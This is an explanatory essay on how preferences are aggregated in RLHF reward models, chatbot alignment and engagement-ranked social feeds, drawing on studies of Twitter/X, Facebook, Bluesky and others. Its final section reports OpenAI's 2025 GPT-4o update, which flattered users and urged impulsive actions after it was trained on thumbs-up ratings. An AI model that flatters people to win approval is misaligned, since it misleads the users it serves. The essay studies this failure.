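RLHF can do much worse than the Borda count when the developer keeps the chatbot close to the original model. For example, annotators might mostly compare answers X and Y with a popular answer Z, which the original model almost never gives. A tiny minority loves Y, while nearly everyone else gets a little value from X and none from Y. Because of the minority, Y does slightly better than X against Z, so the reward model scores Y higher. The penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the chatbot from giving Z, so it gives Y, the worse of the other two. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *b* in such cases, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

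### When the best answer is a lottery

Nash learning doesn't use scores. It trains the chatbot so that people would not, on average, prefer any rival chatbot's answers to its own. Training looks for an equilibrium of a game in which the chatbot and a rival each choose answers, and the one whose answer more people prefer wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that for a single prompt, without a penalty for drifting, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random with suitable odds. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes a maximal lottery as a randomised version of an option that beats every other in a majority vote.

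A lottery makes sense when majority preferences form a cycle, as with the three voters who each ranked A, B and C differently. If a third of annotators share each voter's ranking, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why no scores can fit this pattern. To predict a two-thirds majority, A's score must be 0.69 higher than B's, B's must be 0.69 higher than C's, and C's must be 0.69 higher than A's. The differences should add up to zero, because the circle ends at the score where it began, but they add up to 2.08. The reward model gives all three answers the same score, and the chatbot keeps giving whichever one the original model favoured. Whichever answer that is, there is another that two-thirds of the annotators prefer. If the chatbot gives each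 answer a third of the time, it ties with every alternative.

Nash learning doesn't always mix answers. In the poem example, a 60% majority prefers blunt to both others, so the chatbot would always be blunt, and the other 40% would always get the answer they like least. If the majority only slightly prefers blunt to tactful, the compromise that the Borda count picks is better for the group. Nash learning's guarantee is about the worst case, so other methods can give better results for some populations.

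This guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to every group on a list, using what a chatbot company already knows about its users. The company could run Nash learning separately for each group if the groups didn't overlap, but a user may be both a student and a parent and can receive only one answer at a time. The paper's algorithm keeps a lottery for each group, blends the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. Each group gets the same guarantee as the population did, measured against the best single lottery for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer, the group can get close to the best possible result.

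They tested the algorithm by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. With groups based on income, the college chatbot could give the aid information to the students who need it without bothering the rest. But the company would have to know students' incomes and to have realized beforehand that income was a relevant way to group them. The approach also works only where people can receive different answers, so it can't help choose a default that everyone shares.

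### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count always ranks the preferred answer higher. A real reward model may not, because it calculates scores from the answers' features, so changing one answer's score also changes others.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with a small example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In the example, answers have two features, accuracy and warmth, and an annotator gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1. The reward model also uses a weighted sum, but the squares of its two weights must add up to 1. After the annotator compares all three pairs of answers in the table, the best weights the model can find are about 1 for accuracy and 0.004 for warmth.

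| | Accuracy | Warmth | Annotator's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plain answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly warmer answer | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The annotator prefers the warmer answer to the plain one, but the reward model ranks the plain one higher. Because the weights are limited, putting more weight on accuracy leaves less for other features. Two of the comparisons involve a large difference in accuracy, so putting nearly all the weight there reduces the loss most. The remaining comparison involves such a small difference that getting it wrong barely increases the loss.

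Here the limit is explicit, and the failure happens with a single annotator. In a group, disagreement can have the same effect without an explicit limit. When annotators are divided over a pair of answers, a large score difference in either direction increases the training loss, which keeps the weights small. The model can then get a comparison wrong that everyone agrees on because doing so improves its fit to the disputed ones.

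A more flexible reward model won't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a small neural network with limits on its weights. In Dong, Yu and Poupart's analysis, richer features let a model distinguish more answers, but they also expose more circular majorities that no scores can fit. In their experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

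Choosing the comparisons more carefully is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, a weighted-sum reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly and the two answers are equally far apart in every pair. Even then, the model can contradict a consistent majority.

This failure matters more when developers train a chatbot on a few written principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, than when they use comparisons from thousands of annotators, who will rarely all agree. If each principle is treated as a voter, the vote will often be unanimous, and the chatbot could still learn to prefer an answer that is worse by every principle.

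### Who gains from the chatbot, and who could game it

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the poem example, the annotators who like the blunt answer could pretend to prefer the evasive answer to the tactful one. If more than a third of them did so, the tactful answer's average would fall below 60% and the blunt answer would win. One annotator among thousands can hardly affect the result, but an organised group could. Gibbard's theorem implies that switching to another voting rule won't generally remove the problem.

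Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion under different assumptions. In their model, the chatbot faces a series of choices between two answers and picks each answer with the probability that the reward model predicts. They prove that everyone then gets the same average benefit as if the chatbot had asked a randomly drawn annotator each time. If annotators never make mistakes, they do best by reporting honestly, because misreporting a preference can only make the chatbot more likely to do something they dislike. But if the developer pushes the chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer nearly every time, instead of matching the predicted probabilities, annotators again have a reason to misreport.

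Their approach starts by measuring how the chatbot affects each person. They describe an answer by its features and a person by how much weight that person puts on each feature. On average, the chatbot's choices have more of some features and less of others than random choices would. Multiplying these differences by a person's weights and adding the results gives that person's gain or loss. Because this is a simple sum, a designer can look for the chatbot with the highest total benefit among those that leave nobody below a chosen floor. The solution gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor.

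They calculated these gains for 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Pooled RLHF and maximising total benefit both left some annotators worse off than if the chatbot had chosen at random. A floor prevents such losses but lowers the average gain, and most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people. A floor of zero compares each person only with their own starting point, so it doesn't require benefits to be comparable between people, though adding up everyone's benefits still does. The designer also has to know which choices came from the same annotator.

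### The case for current practice

Many of these results describe the worst case, which may be far from what happens in ordinary tasks. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has worked well where annotators largely agree. If nearly everyone prefers code that runs to code that doesn't, any sensible aggregation rule will pick the code that runs, and the remaining disagreement may be noise. In the food-charity data, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people mostly differed in how much they cared, not in which direction. But the annotators who compared chatbot answers often wanted opposite things, so we can't safely assume agreement for chatbots in general.

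When people disagree, the Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. In the poem example, the tactful answer was everyone's first or second choice. A shared assistant may be right to give such answers, since it has little information about the people it talks to. Critics reply that the same tendency rewards bland answers, which might not satisfy someone who wants an honest opinion of their poem.

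The tendency to favor compromise also has limits. Suppose the college chatbot could give a third answer, with one line about aid and the rest about other things, and every student ranked it second. The answer without aid would still win 80% of its comparisons, while the compromise would win 50%. The chatbot would therefore leave out aid, even though including one line about it would have made the answer almost no worse for most students.

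## Feeds and chatbots tuned to users' clicks and ratings

Annotators who compare chatbot answers know that a company wants their judgement, but people scrolling through a feed or chatting with an assistant are mostly just using it while the company collects their clicks, replies and ratings. This evidence is plentiful, costs little to collect, and comes from the people the system serves instead of from hired labellers. But someone still has to decide what a click or a rating means, and both social media platforms and OpenAI have had problems doing so.

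### How a feed scores a post

Most large platforms rank posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In March 2023 Twitter, since renamed X, published its formula for doing this, which no major platform had done before. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains how it works. For each user and post, machine-learning models predict the probability of several actions, such as liking the post or replying to it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight for that action and adds up the results:

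$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,p_{\text{like}} + w_{\text{reply}}\,p_{\text{reply}} + \dots$$

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. In January 2026 X published a newer version that makes its predictions using a model based on the language model Grok, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. This version still adds up weighted probabilities. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 predicted actions, including the time a user spends on a post. Actions such as blocking the author or reporting the post have negative weights.

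The predictions are specific to each user, but the weights are the same for everyone, and the platform's engineers often change them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, and a user called Ines has the following chances of reacting to two posts.

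| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 30% | 1% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| An insulting political post | 2% | 5% | 1.37 | 0.07 |

The political post comes first if the weight on replies is above 7, and the photos come first if it is below 7. Ines replies to political posts because they annoy her, so she would be better off with a low weight. Theo has the same chances of reacting, but he replies because he enjoys an argument, so a high weight suits him and no single weight is right for both.

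Ines and Theo each have their own feed, so the platform can show them different posts. But it makes a single decision for all its users about which actions count as signs of wanting something, and how much each one counts.

### Working back from a click to a wish

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that the platform treats finding out what Ines wants as if it were as easy as predicting what she will do. Prediction only requires enough data. To find out what she wants, the designer must work back from her behaviour to a mental state that the data don't record. Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem and compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, but turning that time into a distance requires physics, since the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring what someone wants from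 their behaviour requires a theory too, but designers easily overlook this because it seems that anybody could read behaviour directly.

A simple model shows why more data won't help. Suppose someone's tendency to open a post is the sum of how much they value it, *v*, and how strongly it grabs their attention, *g*. They will open a post with a *v* of 3 and a *g* of 0 as often as one with a *v* of 0 and a *g* of 3. A billion clicks would give a very precise estimate of the sum, but no way to tell how much of it is *v* and how much is *g*.

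A second kind of action can separate the two. Suppose people save posts for later more thoughtfully than they open them, so that *g* has only half its usual effect. If the tendency to open a post is 3 and the tendency to save it is 2, then

$$v + g = 3, \qquad v + \tfrac{1}{2}g = 2$$

which gives a *g* of 2 and a *v* of 1. But if *g* has no effect at all on saving, *v* is 2. The designer has to get the size of that effect from psychology, because the clicks and saves fit either assumption.

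Kleinberg et al. draw their main evidence from an audit of Facebook. Its feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. In India, it did the same to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. When asked how much they wanted to see these posts, people valued both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which learn from a slower, more deliberate choice, didn't have this bias. The two systems may differ in other ways, but a laboratory experiment supports the explanation that the bias comes from quick choices, since people seemed to favour their own group more under time pressure.

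### What Twitter amplified

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

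The second set of tweets matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
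| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the most recent tweets, so by that measure they preferred the algorithm. But by their own account they preferred it only slightly, and for political tweets they preferred to see the most recent ones.

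Milli and colleagues also made a third timeline from each reader's roughly 20 tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides were not significantly better than with the algorithm's timeline.

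The Facebook audit had found the opposite, that stated preferences reduced the bias towards one's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, unlike favouring one's own race or religion. If so, asking people to reflect won't remove this political bias.

It is normal to want to see less from people one disagrees with, but if millions of people get their wish, voters will hear less from the other side. A feed for one person could follow that person's survey answers. A platform that serves a whole electorate may have reasons not to follow them, but adding up the answers won't reveal those reasons, because the survey asked each person only about their own timeline.

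Milli and colleagues got better results when they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. The timeline then contained much less hostility, without showing people more tweets from their own side. With only three possible scores, ties were bound to be common, so the designers could often apply their own preference without overruling anyone's.

These results come from a small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. Readers might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were more of them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%).

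### Declared values and the weight on replies

In the autumn of 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and concern for nature. They had a language model identify the values expressed in posts, then compared each person's ranking of the values with how strongly those values featured in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are opposite.

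People followed accounts that fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. But the posts that the algorithm favoured from those accounts had an average correlation of −0.15 with people's values.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a repeat of the study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
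| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues think replies are the likely cause. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to confront someone. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but if each reply counted 27 times as much as any other action, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. Democrats who argue with posts they object to would then be shown more such posts, and argue more.

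The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The analysis of people's own reactions used 961 actions by 149 participants, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but over 90% of the recorded actions were likes and reposts, which followed people's values.

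Declared values may also be a poor measure of what people want from a feed. Someone can rank caring as their highest value and still open X for football and jokes. Milli and colleagues asked about the tweets themselves, and people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall. Both studies found engagement to be a flawed guide, but people were asked about their values in one and about tweets in the other, so a designer who wanted to follow stated preferences would have to choose between the two.

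The Stanford researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks a person's feed by their declared values. Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that reflect little more than personal taste.

### How a feed changes the behaviour it learns from

The smart pantry that kept buying Doritos misread its owner's preferences and also changed what the owner ate. In Kleinberg et al.'s version of the story, the owner had compromised with themselves by keeping only a few small bags in the house. When the small bags disappeared, the pantry bought large ones, so the owner ate more, which looked like evidence of an even stronger preference. An economist can learn from a shopper's purchases because the economist doesn't stock the shop, whereas a platform that learns from clicks has usually chosen what there was to click on.

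Experiments have found different results on how much feeds change their users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects. If a feed changes users' opinions, a later survey of what they want will partly measure the feed's effect, so stated preferences have this problem too.

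Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could test ranking rules without a platform's cooperation. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One group had a feed that maximised predicted engagement, and another had a chronological feed. A third group had a feed that gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to constructive posts.

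Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to think their network was more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Such misperceptions could mislead a system that learned a group's norms from what its members tolerate, since people may put up with toxic posts only because they think everyone else does.

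However, people's own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. This is evidence against a rapid spiral in which the feed makes users angrier and then learns from their anger, at least over two months on a left-leaning network. After the election, users of the third feed also enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed. Northwestern University reports that a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. Making those users less prominent involves deciding how much each person should count, and it seems to have done other users little harm.

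### Candid actions and considered judgements

Economists have good reasons to trust actions. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences can be poor predictors of behaviour, and that people may tell researchers what they think they want to hear. Many people would rather say they want balanced reporting than admit they enjoy celebrity gossip. Kleinberg et al. add that quick, automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones, particularly in situations where people have had plenty of practice.

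Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on the two kinds of preference. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both from a person's reactions to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts. Each then received the article the models predicted they would most want to read, the one they would ideally want to read, or a random one. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the first two recommendations differed. Scores in every row but the first are on a seven-point scale.

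| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The results partly support both sides. Clicks did indicate what people enjoyed, so they didn't only reflect compulsion. But people felt better off with the articles they clicked on less, and they were willing to pay about 19% more for a service that recommended those articles. A platform that looked only at clicks would pick the service its users valued less. These findings are based on one article per person, and people who feel better off right after reading about personal finance may not be better off a year later.

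The models had to perform inversion, inferring people's ideals from their behaviour, namely how inclined they were to read each article now and to save it for later. The researchers had asked the first group about both their ideals and these reactions, so they could learn how the two relate and apply that link to thousands of people whose ideals they hadn't asked about. The method assumes that the link is much the same for everyone, so telling Ines from Theo would still be difficult.

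*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines how Americans aged 18 to 24 explain this gap. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Of the 38 people who completed the screening and used social media for news, 34 showed this gap. The researchers excluded the other four and analyzed interviews with 20 people, so the interviews describe only how people with a gap think about it.

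Each interviewee then arranged a feed for an invented person. These feeds were of higher quality than one designed for engagement, and the interviewees found them more satisfying. They put accuracy and diversity first, but also included posts the person would find entertaining or relevant. The researchers used an invented person so that interviewees would feel less pressure to look good. That may have worked, but people also tend to choose worthier things for others than for themselves, so the interviewees might not use these feeds themselves.

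Platforms can use both engagement and what users say they want. Many already ask users how interested they are in a post, or let them click "show less", and train models to predict the answers. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven platforms agreed that using such surveys can make users more likely to return. Platforms still rely mostly on engagement because survey answers are rare and platforms that sell advertising want people to stay longer.

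Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) try to resolve the dispute in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. Respecting people's choices leaves their mistakes uncorrected, while nudging everybody towards the same behaviour ignores real differences between them. The paper proposes that an algorithm could act as a thinking partner, helping each person work out what they would want after reflection. This suits one person with time to talk, but for a feed it would have to happen often enough to guide thousands of small choices. The algorithm could also influence what people decide they want.

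### Users who rate together

The listeners in Cen and colleagues' music experiment adjusted their clicks to improve their own recommendations. Clicks also affect other people's feeds, because a recommender infers a person's unknown preferences from the behaviour of similar people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of such platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others see. Some users take part in organised campaigns. On TikTok, for example, readers have agreed to boost books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

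Fedorova and colleagues work out when such a campaign can succeed. In their model, the recommender learns only the strongest patterns in a large table of ratings, because it doesn't have enough data to learn the weak ones. Suppose nine readers each rate a popular novel 1, four others each rate a book of poems 1, and all the other ratings are 0. The table contains two patterns. Their strengths, called singular values, are the square roots of nine and four, or 3 and 2. If the recommender can only detect patterns stronger than 2.05, it learns nothing about the four poetry readers and recommends the novel to everyone.

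Now suppose four of the novel readers also rate the poems 0.9, although they have no interest in them. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 2.10, which the recommender can detect, so all thirteen readers get the book they like best. If the four had rated the poems above 1, the recommender would have classified them as poetry readers and given them the wrong book. Members of a campaign therefore have to exaggerate enough for the recommender to detect the minority's taste, but not so much that it gets their own taste wrong.

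When Fay exaggerated how much she wanted the robot in the garden, she gained at Dana and Eli's expense. Here, the people who misreport gain nothing for themselves, and nobody ends up with a worse book. The platform also benefits, because either its recommendations improve or the campaign adds to the engagement it is trying to maximise. If the platform detected and removed these insincere ratings, the remaining ratings would be more sincere, but its recommendations would get worse.

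In a test with data from the book site Goodreads, Fedorova and colleagues trained a recommender on the records of real readers, then added simulated campaigns for ten little-known books. The targeted readers got much better recommendations, with very little loss of overall accuracy. But the simulated campaigns recruited 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, far more than a real campaign would be likely to recruit. Bots could use the same technique, as could groups that want to make something less visible with bad reviews, and a recommender that uses only ratings has no information about the intentions behind them.

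### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours.

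OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

For example, suppose the main signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.3 points, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. The frank answer still wins by 0.1 if only one new signal is added, but the flattering answer wins by 0.1 if both are. OpenAI has not published the actual weights of its signals, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment, so the thumbs data were probably one cause among several.

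OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but the ones it used to approve releases did not measure flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and score well on a test that counts the same ratings. The expert testers noticed something because they compared the model with a written description of how it should behave, which explicitly discourages flattery.

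A thumbs-up is a stated preference, yet it failed in the same way as a click. People gave it in the moment, about a single answer, without seeing how many such answers would affect them over time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people what they want therefore doesn't guarantee a considered answer, which also depends on when they are asked and whether they know enough to judge.

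OpenAI kept using user feedback, but said it would add tests for flattery, allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when user tests look good, give more weight to its expert testers, and let volunteers try some models early. These changes let people with a considered view of the model's behaviour overrule users' immediate reactions. They also give the company more control over the decision.

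OpenAI had 500 million weekly users and acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised a choice of personalities and easier ways to adjust the model, which would let someone who wants blunt criticism ask for it. But personalisation would not have prevented the flattery if each person's assistant had learned from that person's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people who reward praise would have got more of it. For the default, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to gather broader, democratic feedback, which would mean asking people how the assistant should treat everyone, as well as whether they liked its last answer.
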